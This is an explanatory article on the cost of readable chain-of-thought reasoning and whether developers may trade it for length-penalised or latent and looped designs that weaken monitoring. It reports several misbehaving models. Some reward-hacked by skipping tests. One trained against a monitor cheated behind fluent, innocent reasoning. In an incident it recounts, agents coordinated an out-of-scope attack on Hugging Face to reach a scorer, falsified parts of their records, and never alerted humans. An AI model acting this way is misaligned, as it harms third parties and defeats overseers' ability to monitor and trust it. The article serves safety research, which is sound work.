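# Will efficiency pressure push AI developers to give up human-readable reasoning?

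## What readable reasoning is and what it is used for

The leading AI models of 2026 are large language models that work through hard problems by writing out their reasoning in words before they act or answer. Researchers call this text the chain of thought. Developers adopted it because models solve more problems with it than without it, and its value for safety was a by-product. The text is mostly ordinary language, so a monitor, which can be a person but is more often a second model, can read it for signs that the first model is cheating on its task or deceiving someone. But every word takes time and computing power to write, which gives developers a reason to shorten the text or to build models that reason in internal numbers that nobody can read.

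### Why models write their working down

A language model reads and writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. To produce a token, the model runs the text so far through a stack of layers, each of which computes on the output of the layer before it. One run through the stack is called a forward pass. The model then chooses a token, appends it to the text and starts the next pass at the first layer. Developers fix the number of layers when they design the model, so a single pass can perform only a limited number of sequential steps, however hard the question is.

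For example, suppose a model has three layers and each layer can do one step of arithmetic. The task is to start with 3, multiply by 4, add 5, double the result, subtract 9, multiply by 3 and add 6. In one forward pass, the layers produce 12, 17 and 34, which leaves three steps undone. The model could only guess if it had to answer at this point, but if it can write down "34", the next pass starts from that number and produces 25, 75 and finally 81. Real models have many more layers and do not divide arithmetic so neatly, but they run into the same kind of limit on longer problems.

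The second pass cannot access the 34 without the written token. It can look back at numbers from the first pass, but each layer reads only what lower layers produced, and the 34 came out of the top layer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that in transformers, the design behind nearly all leading models, results can travel from later layers back to earlier ones only through the chain of thought. The text therefore serves as the model's working memory when a problem is long enough.

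Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind, made this argument measurable in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through something readable, and they calculate upper limits on it for Google's Gemma 3 models. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, applied their own version of the measure to open-weight models, whose internals anyone can download. Depth closely tracked the number of layers, with some exceptions, and has grown slowly over recent years. Models' capabilities within that depth have grown faster. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measured the length of task, in human working time, that models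 can complete without written reasoning, and found that it has doubled roughly every year. So models still need written reasoning for some tasks, but the set of those tasks is shrinking.

### Written, understood and shown

The argument about layers does not imply that people can understand what a model writes or that a company must publish it. Discussions of "hidden reasoning" often treat readability and publication as one issue, but developers decide them separately and they have different consequences.

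Whether a model writes out its reasoning depends on how difficult the task is and on the model's training and design. Some designs let a model do more of its work through latent reasoning, which uses internal numbers instead of text, and this leaves less to read.

A written chain of thought is useful to a monitor only if the monitor can rely on it. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, a March 2025 OpenAI study by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, distinguishes two ways the text can fail. It may be illegible to the monitor, as French would be to a monitor that knows only English, or it may be unfaithful, meaning that it leaves out information the monitor needs. The study defines faithfulness relative to one property of the model's output. If the question is whether a piece of code cheats, a faithful chain of thought contains all the information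 relevant to predicting the answer, but it can omit everything else. If a monitor predicts the property correctly, the text must have been both faithful and legible to that monitor, but if every monitor fails, researchers cannot tell whether the text was illegible or unfaithful. Baker and colleagues conclude that developers should care more about monitorability, which is how well a monitor does a given job in practice, than about faithfulness in the abstract.

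Experiments have repeatedly found that models' written reasoning omits considerations that influenced their answers. Korbak (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk based on the position paper, argues that such results overstate the problem because researchers tend to use questions the models could have answered without writing anything. On those questions, the written reasoning can be just for show. Korbak says it is often quite faithful on hard tasks. This is a reasonable reading of the evidence, but it gives no reassurance about harmful acts that take little thought.

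Whether to show the text to customers is a separate decision. A company can keep the full chain of thought for its own monitors and give users a summary written by a separate model, as Baker and colleagues recommend. Before refusing a request for a dangerous chemical, a model may write down facts about the chemical. A company that displayed this raw text would be tempted to train the model to keep it presentable, which could also teach the model to conceal its intentions. Korbak and colleagues see the same danger but make no recommendation on whether to show users the text.

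A company that hides readable reasoning from its users has thus not given it up, and may be protecting it, but outsiders can check less. For example, *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares monitors that could see an agent's reasoning with monitors that could not. It reports that OpenAI asked that only OpenAI's own models monitor the GPT-5 transcripts with visible reasoning.

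### Catching cheats during training

The OpenAI study of March 2025 provided the first solid numbers on how useful it is to read a model's reasoning. Its models are now several generations old, but its design is still instructive. OpenAI was training what was then its most advanced reasoning model by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. The tasks were programming jobs, and the model earned a reward when its code passed a set of automatic tests. The model found two general tricks. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the software skip them. Earning a reward by exploiting flaws like these, without doing the job, is called reward hacking.

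Baker and colleagues used two versions of a monitor to look for cheating, both based on GPT-4o, an older and weaker model. One version saw only the agent's actions and final outputs, while the other also saw its chain of thought. Both tricks left recognisable strings in the code, so a simple text search could later find where they had occurred.

| What the monitor saw | Early-exit trick caught | Test-skipping trick caught | Both together |
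|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs only | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Actions, outputs and chain of thought | 93% | 97% | 95% |

About 77% of the flags from the monitor with the chain of thought matched one of the two tricks, compared with 81% for the monitor without it, so the gain did not come from flagging everything. Some of the remaining flags may have caught other kinds of cheating. The monitor with the chain of thought also flagged the test-skipping trick before the human team noticed it. But both tricks were crude and frequent, and the researchers had no comparable ground truth for subtle ones.

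A second experiment tested what happens when a developer uses the monitor in training as well as to watch the model. The team rewarded a less advanced model only if its code passed the tests and its chain of thought did not set off the monitor. This model cheated less and produced more honest solutions than one trained without the monitor condition. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it. The model would describe sensible ways to fix the code in fluent English, then alter a test so that it would pass. The monitor in this experiment saw only the reasoning and not the actions, which made it easier to fool than a monitor in normal use. Still, the result shows that a chain of thought can stay readable while it stops being informative, and that a developer without an independent measure of cheating would mistake this for an improvement.

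### Reconstructing the Hugging Face attack

Sixteen months later, investigators also used chains of thought to explain misbehaviour after it had happened. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can break into software through a specified flaw. It launched tens of thousands of agents (models that act through tools such as a command line) and intended them to work in isolation. Some tasks were impossible. Agents found a way to leave one another messages, and about 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

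Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining what had happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought. The agents had worked out early on how to generate the correct answers to their tasks and could have handed them in. A log of their actions alone would not have explained why they didn't, but their reasoning does. They had inferred from a paper about ExploitGym that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer that came from the wrong method. OpenAI was running no such check, so the attack was largely a search for information about a scorer that did not exist in the form the agents assumed. Among 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97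 cited getting access to the scorer or information about it as a reason, according to a model's classification that the investigators did not have time to inspect closely.

The chains of thought also help show whether the agents knew the attack was out of scope. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Many others acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, but very few held back because of it. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none did. Some agents had falsified small parts of the record of their actions to test a method for deceiving the scorer, but the investigators saw no similar interest in falsifying the reasoning.

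This evidence has weaknesses. Snippets of reasoning were hard to interpret without a lot of context, and there were so many that the investigators had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They report that it made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. The public can check even less, because OpenAI allowed the published account to quote only thirty snippets verbatim, and the rest are paraphrased.

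In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it reviewed chains of thought from training and found that cheating had increased over the training runs behind the models involved, and that training had sometimes rewarded it. OpenAI also estimates that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is a company judging its own system in hindsight, but the estimate is plausible because the agents were so open in what they wrote. Their reasoning was readable throughout, but no monitor read it in time. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the use of models for internal coding, not on research runs like this one, and it detected suspicious activity only on 19 July, six days after the last meaningful attack.

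### The warning of July 2025

A year before the attack, researchers from competing laboratories, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, joined academics and members of the UK AI Security Institute in a position paper that asked developers not to lose this source of evidence by accident. All of them wrote in a personal capacity. In the paper, Korbak and colleagues gave two reasons to expect a chain of thought to be informative. Models need to write out their reasoning on hard tasks, because of the design described above, and they tend to do so anyway on easier ones. The first reason is stronger, because a habit can change with training or with a model's awareness that someone is reading.

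They called the opportunity fragile because ordinary development decisions could end it unintentionally. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers regardless of the language used to reach them, so enough of it might cause the reasoning to drift away from legible English. Developers might also train on the reasoning directly, to make it shorter or more agreeable, and the OpenAI experiment had already shown where that can lead. Because the same model writes both the reasoning and the answer, training the answer to please people may indirectly change the reasoning too. Finally, new architectures might let models reason at length without words. In 2025 the examples were research prototypes, but by September 2026 there were reports that OpenAI had taken a step in that direction with its Astra model, as Hashim (2026) recounts in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*

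The paper asked developers to build good tests of monitorability, publish the results in the system cards that accompany new models, and consider the scores when deciding what to train and release. For example, a developer whose model became harder to monitor during training might go back to an earlier version. A developer that chose an architecture without a monitorable chain of thought should explain why in the system card. The paper did not ask developers to promise to preserve readable reasoning in all circumstances. It said that such a promise might rule out better safety methods, and that a small loss of monitorability could be worth a large improvement in a model's behaviour. It also did not set a minimum level of monitorability for release, because nobody yet knew how much was enough.

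That left the companies to decide whether the efficiency gained by giving up readable reasoning outweighs the reasons to keep it. They also bear the burden of keeping it, which Baker and colleagues had already called the monitorability tax. A developer that wants to go on reading its models' reasoning may have to accept models that are more expensive or somewhat weaker.

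## What readable reasoning costs

Written reasoning is expensive because a model has to produce it one token at a time, so 5,000 tokens take 5,000 forward passes. When a customer sends a model a document, all the tokens already exist, so the model can process them in parallel. This difference is a large part of why developers charge more for the text a model writes than for the text it reads. In late November 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* page listed GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $8 and $40, the same five-to-one ratio.

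Long reasoning also takes up memory. At every layer, the model stores numbers for each token so that later passes can look back at them without repeating the work. If a model has 36 layers and stores 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, at two bytes a number, each token takes up about 147 kilobytes, and 5,000 tokens take up about 0.74 gigabytes. A chip serves many customers at once and must hold these numbers separately for each, so longer reasoning leaves room for fewer customers. Each new pass also has more text to look back over. Prices for very long prompts reflect this. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, a prompt of more than 272,000 tokens doubles the input price and raises the output price by half for the whole request.

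### Five thousand tokens or one thousand

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measured GPT-6 Astra's output at 54 tokens per second. We can use that speed and the list price to calculate how long a customer waits for a given amount of reasoning and how much they pay for it.

| Reasoning per task | Price per task | Writing time per task | Price of a million tasks | Writing time for a million tasks |
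|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 tokens | $0.25 | 93 seconds | $250,000 | 25,700 hours |
| 1,000 tokens | $0.05 | 19 seconds | $50,000 | 5,100 hours |

The shorter reasoning saves $200,000 and about 20,600 hours over a million tasks. Both figures leave out the prompt and the final answer. The dollar figure is based on the price customers pay, so the developer's own saving is probably smaller. Results are similar for other leading models. For example, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists the same output price and a speed of 62 tokens per second, which would cut the longer wait to 80 seconds.

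Someone who asks a single question will hardly notice the twenty cents but may well notice the 74 seconds. Some customers pay a lot for speed. Anthropic charges double for a mode that runs Fable 5.2 up to 2.5 times as fast. OpenAI also charges double for its fast mode, and half price for work that can wait.

Customers can also save money by switching to a cheaper model instead of shortening the reasoning. OpenAI sells GPT-6.1 Sol at $10 per million output tokens, so 5,000 tokens of reasoning cost five cents, the same as 1,000 tokens from Astra. With GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model on the list, a million tasks with 5,000 tokens of reasoning each would cost $2,500. The pressure to shorten reasoning is therefore strongest for tasks that only the best model can do.

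The pressure is also stronger for agents, which work for longer. Artificial Analysis found that Astra at its highest effort setting took 19.2 minutes and cost $6.24 per task on the firm's Intelligence Index, a collection of tests. But reasoning accounts for only part of this cost, because an agent repeatedly rereads text it has already processed. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis estimated that Anthropic's cut in the price of reading stored text, from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens, saved about $1.40 per task on Claude Fable 5.1. Lowering the model's effort from the highest setting to the next one saved $1.04 and reduced its score from 66 to 65.

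Between the lowest and highest of Fable 5.1's five effort settings, output tokens for the whole index rose elevenfold, from 13.1 million to 143.7 million, while the score rose from 58 to 66. Most of the writing at the top setting therefore improves the score on these tests very little, although a few points can matter a great deal to a company that wants to sell the best model.

### How much a token can carry

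Another argument against text is that it discards information. A token from a vocabulary of 131,072 (2<sup>17</sup>) can carry at most 17 bits. The internal state from which the model chooses that token might consist of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits, which is nearly 4,000 times as much. A latent design passes those numbers on directly, so by this count it would seem to offer an enormous gain.

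The comparison greatly overstates what a developer could use. The state could store at most 65,536 bits, but many of its numbers hold overlapping information, and small changes in most of them would not affect what the model does next. Later passes can also read the stored numbers from the lower layers, so the token only has to carry what the model computed in the upper layers. If a result does not fit into one token, the model can write several, and ten tokens can distinguish 2<sup>170</sup> possibilities.

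Models do not use the full 17 bits, because many words in ordinary prose follow almost automatically from the words before them. A model that needed more capacity could write more densely before it stopped using words, though a dense private shorthand might be no easier to monitor than numbers.

A larger channel also doesn't save money by itself. A latent step still needs a run through layers of the model, so replacing one token with one set of numbers takes about as much computation as before. The saving depends on whether the model can finish in fewer steps, which we can't work out from the ratio of bits. The information argument is a reason to think latent reasoning could help with intermediate results that are hard to put into words, but we need experiments to find out how often these occur.

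### The monitorability tax

If a developer wants to pay for readable reasoning, it needs to know what the money buys. The most systematic attempt to measure this is an OpenAI study called *Monitoring Monitorability*, which the company describes in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). The researchers built 13 evaluations, covering 24 test environments, of three kinds:

- Intervention tests change something in the model's input, for example by adding a hint, and ask whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change affected the answer.
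- Process tests use problems with only a few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that requires one of certain theorems, and ask whether a monitor can tell which route the model took.
- Outcome-property tests use behaviour that researchers can measure independently, such as cheating on a programming task, and ask whether a monitor can predict it from the reasoning or the actions.

The score multiplies the monitor's true positive rate (the share of real cases that it flags) by its true negative rate (the share of innocent cases that it doesn't flag). If both rates are 90%, the score is 0.81. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases, and one that never flags anything also scores zero. A monitor that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25.

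Intervention tests need an adjustment, because nobody can tell whether a hint caused any particular answer. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes one. Suppose a model picks a certain answer 20% of the time without a hint and 50% of the time with one. The hint then accounts for at least 30 of those 50 percentage points, or 60% of the times the model gives that answer with the hint. A monitor that flags 60% of those cases scores 1 for true positives, and one that flags 45% scores 0.75. The method multiplies this score by an average of the true negative rates with and without the hint.

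OpenAI found that monitors did much better with the chain of thought than with actions and outputs alone in almost every setting, and that models that reason for longer are generally easier to monitor. But monitorability was very low on Scruples, a test of whether a model's reasoning reveals that it is trying to please the user. Two of the company's large reinforcement learning runs did little harm to monitorability, which rose in their early stages. OpenAI notes that these are only two data points and that much larger runs could turn out differently.

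To test how model size affects monitorability, the researchers trained a family of models, varying the computing power used for initial training by a factor of 100. They gave all the models the same reinforcement learning on maths, science and programming, ran each at several levels of reasoning effort, and compared models of equal ability. Larger models do more computing for each token, so more of their reasoning can happen between one written word and the next. Consistent with this, a small model that reasoned at length could match the ability of a large model that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor.

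The small model needs more computation to match the large one. If the developer spent that extra computation on longer reasoning from the large model instead, it would get a slightly more capable system that was harder to monitor. OpenAI calls this difference in capability the monitorability tax, although it sometimes uses the term for the extra computation. It says only that the loss in capability is small and that the developer gets "far more monitorability" in return. Nine months earlier, Baker and colleagues had used the phrase for a different sacrifice, not training hard on the chain of thought even where such training would improve the model's behaviour in the short run.

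"Small" is a vague basis for policy, and the true tax could be larger than the experiment found. The researchers trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend well. They tested ability on the same kinds of task they had used in training. They also did not compare waiting times, and a small model that needs five times as many tokens must write five times as fast for the customer to wait no longer. A developer can avoid some of the tax by questioning a model only when something looks suspicious. OpenAI found that asking a model about its answer, and reading the reasoning it wrote in response, made monitoring more effective, especially when the original reasoning was short.

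Earlier work had found that making reasoning legible can make models somewhat less accurate. In 2024, OpenAI researchers trained models to write maths solutions that a weaker model could check, and these models were less accurate than ones trained only to be correct. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a similar effect with its R1 model, which tended to mix languages in its reasoning. Rewarding the model for keeping to one language slightly lowered its performance, but DeepSeek kept the reward because it made the text easier to read. Neither result shows that the clearer text was a more accurate account of what the model was doing.

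### Training models to write less

The easiest way to cut the cost of reasoning is to train a model to write less, which requires no new design. OpenAI says it trained Astra to complete tasks in fewer tokens. Models usually write much more than they need to, because ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't reward brevity. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out that a correct answer earns the same reward whether the model wrote 50 tokens or 2,000. A length penalty gives shorter answers a higher reward.

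A badly chosen length penalty can make a model much less accurate. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports an experiment on Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, in which a correct answer earned one point and each token subtracted 0.005 points. On a set of school maths problems, the average response shrank from 78 tokens to 29, while accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. This raised the model's reward, because using 49 fewer tokens added about 0.25 points per problem and the lower accuracy removed only 0.18. The model's responses were also very short to begin with. The paper proposes a latent method as the better alternative, so there was little reason to tune this penalty carefully.

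In *DLER* (2025), Liu, Dong and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA blame such losses on poor training procedures. They used the simplest length penalty, cutting off any response that runs too long. After improving the rest of the procedure, they shortened output by more than 70% and got better accuracy than earlier shortening methods.

Another solution is to penalise length only when the answer is right. *Side effects of length penalty in RL* (2026), a write-up by Luc Feron and a co-author, uses this reward:

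R = accuracy × (1 − α·σ(z))

Accuracy is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The value z is how many standard deviations longer or shorter a response is than the average correct response to the same problem. The function σ turns z into a number between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α at 0.4, a correct response of average length gets a reward of 0.8, one a standard deviation shorter gets 0.89, and one a standard deviation longer gets 0.71. A wrong answer gets 0 however short it is, so the model cannot increase its reward by giving up accuracy for brevity, as the Llama model did.

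Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested how length pressure affects monitoring. They trained three small open-weight models on competition maths problems, using three methods developed by other researchers. ThinkPrune cuts responses off at a fixed limit, so it puts no pressure on those that are already short. L1 states a target length in the prompt and penalises the model for missing it in either direction. The group length penalty compares each response with others to the same problem and favours the shorter correct ones. The table gives results for one of the models, Qwen3-4B. The first two columns of figures come from MATH-500, a set of maths problems, and the last from seven other tasks, most of which involve predicting something about a person, such as whether a patient has diabetes.

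| Training method | Reasoning tokens per problem | Accuracy | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5,497 | 89% | 32.7 |
| ThinkPrune | 1,061 | 93% | 29.0 |
| Group length penalty | 893 | 90% | 23.0 |
| L1, target of 3,000 tokens | 2,474 | 87% | 26.4 |
| L1, target of 1,000 tokens | 752 | 75% | 24.3 |
| L1, target of 512 tokens | 436 | 69% | 24.6 |

ThinkPrune cut the token count from about 5,000 to about 1,000, almost exactly the saving in the worked example, and the model did slightly better on the maths problems. Its accuracy on a broad test of knowledge fell from 87% to 86%.

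To get the faithfulness score, the researchers had other models predict how Qwen3-4B would answer a question similar to one it had already answered. The predictions were right 66.6% of the time without Qwen3-4B's reasoning on the first question and 77.5% of the time with it. That gain of 10.9 points, out of a possible 33.4, gives the score of 32.7. Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and training method. Most of the loss occurred because the models with shortened reasoning answered less consistently, which makes them harder to predict regardless of the reasoning they write. One model that had based its diabetes predictions almost entirely on glucose levels kept naming glucose as the main factor after its predictions had stopped reliably following those levels.

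Monitorability held up better. In one test, the researchers added a user's political or personal views to the context and checked whether the reasoning revealed that the model was adapting its answer to them. No shortened model scored more than 0.08 below its original, even with reasoning up to 70% shorter. In another test, they added a misleading remark to medical questions, such as a claim that most of the doctor's colleagues favoured a wrong answer. Most shortened models' scores fell by 0.1 or less. But with the 512-token target, all three models' scores fell by more than 0.2, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

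The heavily shortened models obscured the remark's influence in two ways. Among Qwen3-8B responses that gave the suggested answer, the share that appeared to ignore the remark rose from 6% to 40%. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned its colleagues' opinion but presented it as agreeing with a conclusion reached on medical grounds. The loss depended more on how much training had compressed a model's reasoning than on the reasoning's final length. Olmo3-7B with the 512-token target wrote more than Qwen3-8B did after ThinkPrune, but it scored 0.49, compared with 0.83 for Qwen3-8B.

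The training that reduced monitorability the most also lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 89% to 69%, so no developer would want to sell the resulting model. In these experiments, at least, milder training avoided much of the cost of readable reasoning and preserved most of the monitorability.

Other studies disagree about whether shortening does any harm. *Side effects of length penalty in RL* reports an improvement. Its researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint, and looked at cases where the hint had changed the answer. The more they had shortened a model's reasoning, the more often it disclosed relying on the hint. An earlier paper had found the opposite, but it counted words such as "professor" as disclosure, even if the model said it would ignore the professor and think for itself. Sampling shorter responses does not by itself explain the improvement, and the write-up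 has no convincing explanation for it. According to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found no consistent effect from a penalty on word count, although some models learned to get around it by reasoning in Chinese, while Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) found that a length penalty reduced monitorability in toy tasks.

These results seem to conflict with OpenAI's finding that longer reasoning is easier to monitor. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) supports that finding, reporting that models with larger token budgets mention hints much more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings. But giving a model more room to write differs from training it to leave out what it does not need. Much of a long chain of thought may be repetition and checking, and a model needs only one sentence to admit that it followed a hint. *Monitorability as a Free Gift*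 (2026) also found that giving a model more room during training may hold back gains in monitorability even when it improves performance.

It is less clear how well monitoring works when the relevant information takes more than a sentence to state, or when the model never writes it down. Feron's write-up gives a small example of the second problem. The researchers asked a model with shortened reasoning to rearrange some code and return all of it. The model made the important changes but often left out later parts that it should have copied unchanged. A second model that read the reasoning could not detect this, because the first had never mentioned its decision to stop. Lewis-Lim and colleagues wanted to test models with shortened reasoning on long tasks with hidden harmful goals, which would be much closer to the Hugging Face attack. In preliminary trials, even models with 32 billion parameters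 could not complete such tasks reliably enough to give a result.

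## Model designs that reason without words

Length penalties make a model write less, but the reasoning it writes is still in words. Other designs move reasoning into the model's internal numbers. Some feed the model's last internal state back in as its next input, in place of a token or alongside one. Looped models, also called recurrent-depth models, run a block of layers several times before producing each token, so they do more computation between one token and the next.

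### Feeding the internal state back

The best-known design that feeds a model's internal state back into it is Meta's Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues built it on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and described it in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). An ordinary model starts each pass with the numbers that represent the last token it wrote. Coconut skips the token and sends the top layer's numbers back to the first layer. If the model has reached 34 halfway through a calculation, it can continue without writing "34". A marker after the question switches the model into this mode, and after a fixed number of steps another marker switches it back to words.

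Nobody can write examples of good internal states for a model to imitate, so the researchers first trained the model on complete written solutions. They then replaced the written steps in order, each with one or two latent steps, until no written reasoning was left. They scored the model only on the remaining text, so the latent steps could hold whatever helped to predict it.

| Version of GPT-2 | School maths (GSM8k) | Logic puzzles (ProsQA) |
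|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| No reasoning | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Coconut without the gradual replacement | 14.4% | 76.1% |
| Gradual removal of written steps, no latent steps | 21.6% | 95.5% |

On the maths problems, Coconut took about a third as many steps as written reasoning but was less accurate. On the puzzles, which involve finding a path through a web of made-up categories, it was far more accurate. Hao and colleagues think this is because a written step commits the model to one path, while an internal state can keep several open. In one puzzle, the model gave its most likely option a probability of 33% after the first latent step, but after the second it gave 87% to a concept from a different branch.

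The last row of the table weakens this explanation. A model trained with its written steps gradually removed, and no latent steps added, did almost as well on the puzzles, so most of the gain there must have come from the training schedule. Latent steps raised accuracy on the maths problems from 21.6% to 34.1%, which is better evidence that they help.

Experiments with this kind of design are still small. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reproduced Coconut and a related method, CODI, on models of up to 4 billion parameters. In *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens. Their design combines the written token with the top layer's state to make the next input. The models matched or came close to ordinary ones trained on about 1.5 times as much text, and they often wrote shorter reasoning.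 The models still produce normal text, but a monitor can't assume that their reasoning has to pass through that text.

### Running the same layers again

In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) built a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters and trained it on about 800 billion tokens. Two opening layers turn the text into internal numbers. A block of four layers combines these numbers with a random starting state to produce a new state, then runs again on the new state and the original numbers. After the last round, two closing layers turn the result into a token. With 32 rounds, the computation passes through 132 layers (2 + 4 × 32 + 2), although the model has only eight. The number of rounds varied at random during training, so users can choose it when they run the model.

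The finished model solved almost none of the GSM8k maths problems with one round and between 35% and 42% with 32 rounds, depending on how strictly the researchers scored the answers. They also trained a twin that went through the block only once. After 180 billion tokens of training, the looped model solved about 9% of the problems and its twin about 2%. The gap was smaller on questions that mostly require recalling scientific facts. But the twin did much less computation per token, so this comparison doesn't show whether looping uses computing power better than a larger model would.

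Later studies controlled for this. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi, 2026) studied models that use only some of their parameters for each token. With equal training computation, at the scale of a trillion tokens, a looped model matched an ordinary one about twice its size on reasoning tests. *Closing the Loop* (2026) compared models that use equal computation to produce an answer. Its looped model came close to an ordinary 3.9-billion-parameter model on reasoning and reading comprehension with only 37% as many parameters. The looped model therefore needed less memory, but it generated text no faster and cost 1.4 times as much to train.

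In November 2026 two companies announced looped models for general use. Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Mini has 26.4 billion parameters and runs its middle layers three times. GLM-5.4, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 750 billion parameters and is the largest looped model whose design is public. *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* (Maier, 2026) reports that 28 of the model's 78 layers run twice, so each token goes through 106 layers in total. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses recurrent depth too.

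Z.ai has published no benchmark scores for the full model, but it compared looped and unlooped versions of a model with 30 billion parameters. The looped version used about 10% more training computation. Looping raised the score on a maths competition from 19% to 30% and on graduate-level science questions from 48% to 56%. It also shortened the output by 2% to about 15%.

That saving is small compared with the computation the loop adds. Running 106 layers instead of 78 adds 36% to the work per token. Even if the full model wrote 15% fewer tokens, it would run about 16% more layers per answer. A developer that only wants cheaper reasoning would do better with a length penalty. Looping is more attractive to a developer that wants a more capable model without storing more parameters.

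### How far a model can reason unseen

Both kinds of design increase a model's opaque serial depth, but by very different amounts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate this depth by breaking the model down into simple operations on one or two numbers and mapping how they connect. They mark the readable points, such as written tokens, and count the operations on the longest path that avoids those points. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step. For example, a model can sum eight numbers by adding four pairs at once, then two pairs, then the last pair, which gives a depth of three instead of the seven needed to add the numbers one at a time.

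The method gives only an upper limit on a model's depth, because there might always be a shorter way to compute the same thing. For Gemma 3 models, the limit ranges from 4,490 for the smallest model analysed to 11,662 for the largest. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 to the largest model's limit.

The result depends on what counts as readable, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave to the user. Sheffield and colleagues propose counting text as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand. The developer must also not have added outputs that have no meaning to people, or turned the tokens into a code for another kind of data. Text still counts after ordinary later training, even if a harsh length penalty has made it illegible. A developer can therefore calculate the depth before training starts, but a low figure does not guarantee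 that anyone can follow what the model writes.

Redwood Research, where Sheffield and colleagues did this work, gives an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ text length⌉ + 17)

The width is how many numbers the internal state contains, and the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. With a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens, each layer contributes 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86 operations. We can now compare three versions of a 100-layer model.

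| Design | Layers in a row without readable text | Approximate depth |
|---|---|---|
| Each layer runs once | 100 | 8,600 |
| A block of 40 layers runs three times | 60 + 3 × 40 = 180 | 15,480 |
| The internal state goes back in for 1,000 steps | 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 | 8,600,000 |

The looped model has less than twice the depth of the ordinary one. Its depth is within the range of existing open-weight models that reason in text, none of which exceeds 17,000, according to Redwood Research. By contrast, feeding the state back for 1,000 steps multiplies the depth by 1,000.

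The two designs pose different risks. Suppose a plan takes 50,000 sequential layers of computation. The looped model needs about 280 passes and has to write a token after nearly every one, so a monitor still has a good chance of seeing the plan. The model with the fed-back state can finish without writing anything. A little looping mainly hides short reasoning, which may be enough for a simple cheat. Unlimited latent reasoning could hide longer planning, such as the planning behind the attack on Hugging Face.

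Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes a research model that can run with different numbers of loops. The company estimated the model's no-CoT time horizon, the measure of unwritten reasoning that Ward and colleagues used. Three passes through the middle layers raised this horizon from 16 seconds of human working time to 37. With more loops, the model's chain of thought became shorter but stayed legible, and its results on sabotage tests showed no upward trend. More loops did not help it recall facts.

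The number of loops could grow, however. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* argues that a 32-layer model looped twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model looped once, but it also describes the worry that a developer might train a model for many loops, release it with few, and raise the number when competitors catch up. In the example above, about 2,500 loops would match the depth of the fed-back state. Existing models stop benefiting long before that. The Thinking Machines research model kept improving on a test of serial reasoning up to ten loops, twice as many as it was trained with. On one science test, Geiping and colleagues' model levelled off somewhere between 8 and 32. But Redwood Research points out that even doubling a model's depth is equivalent to years of growth in ordinary models.

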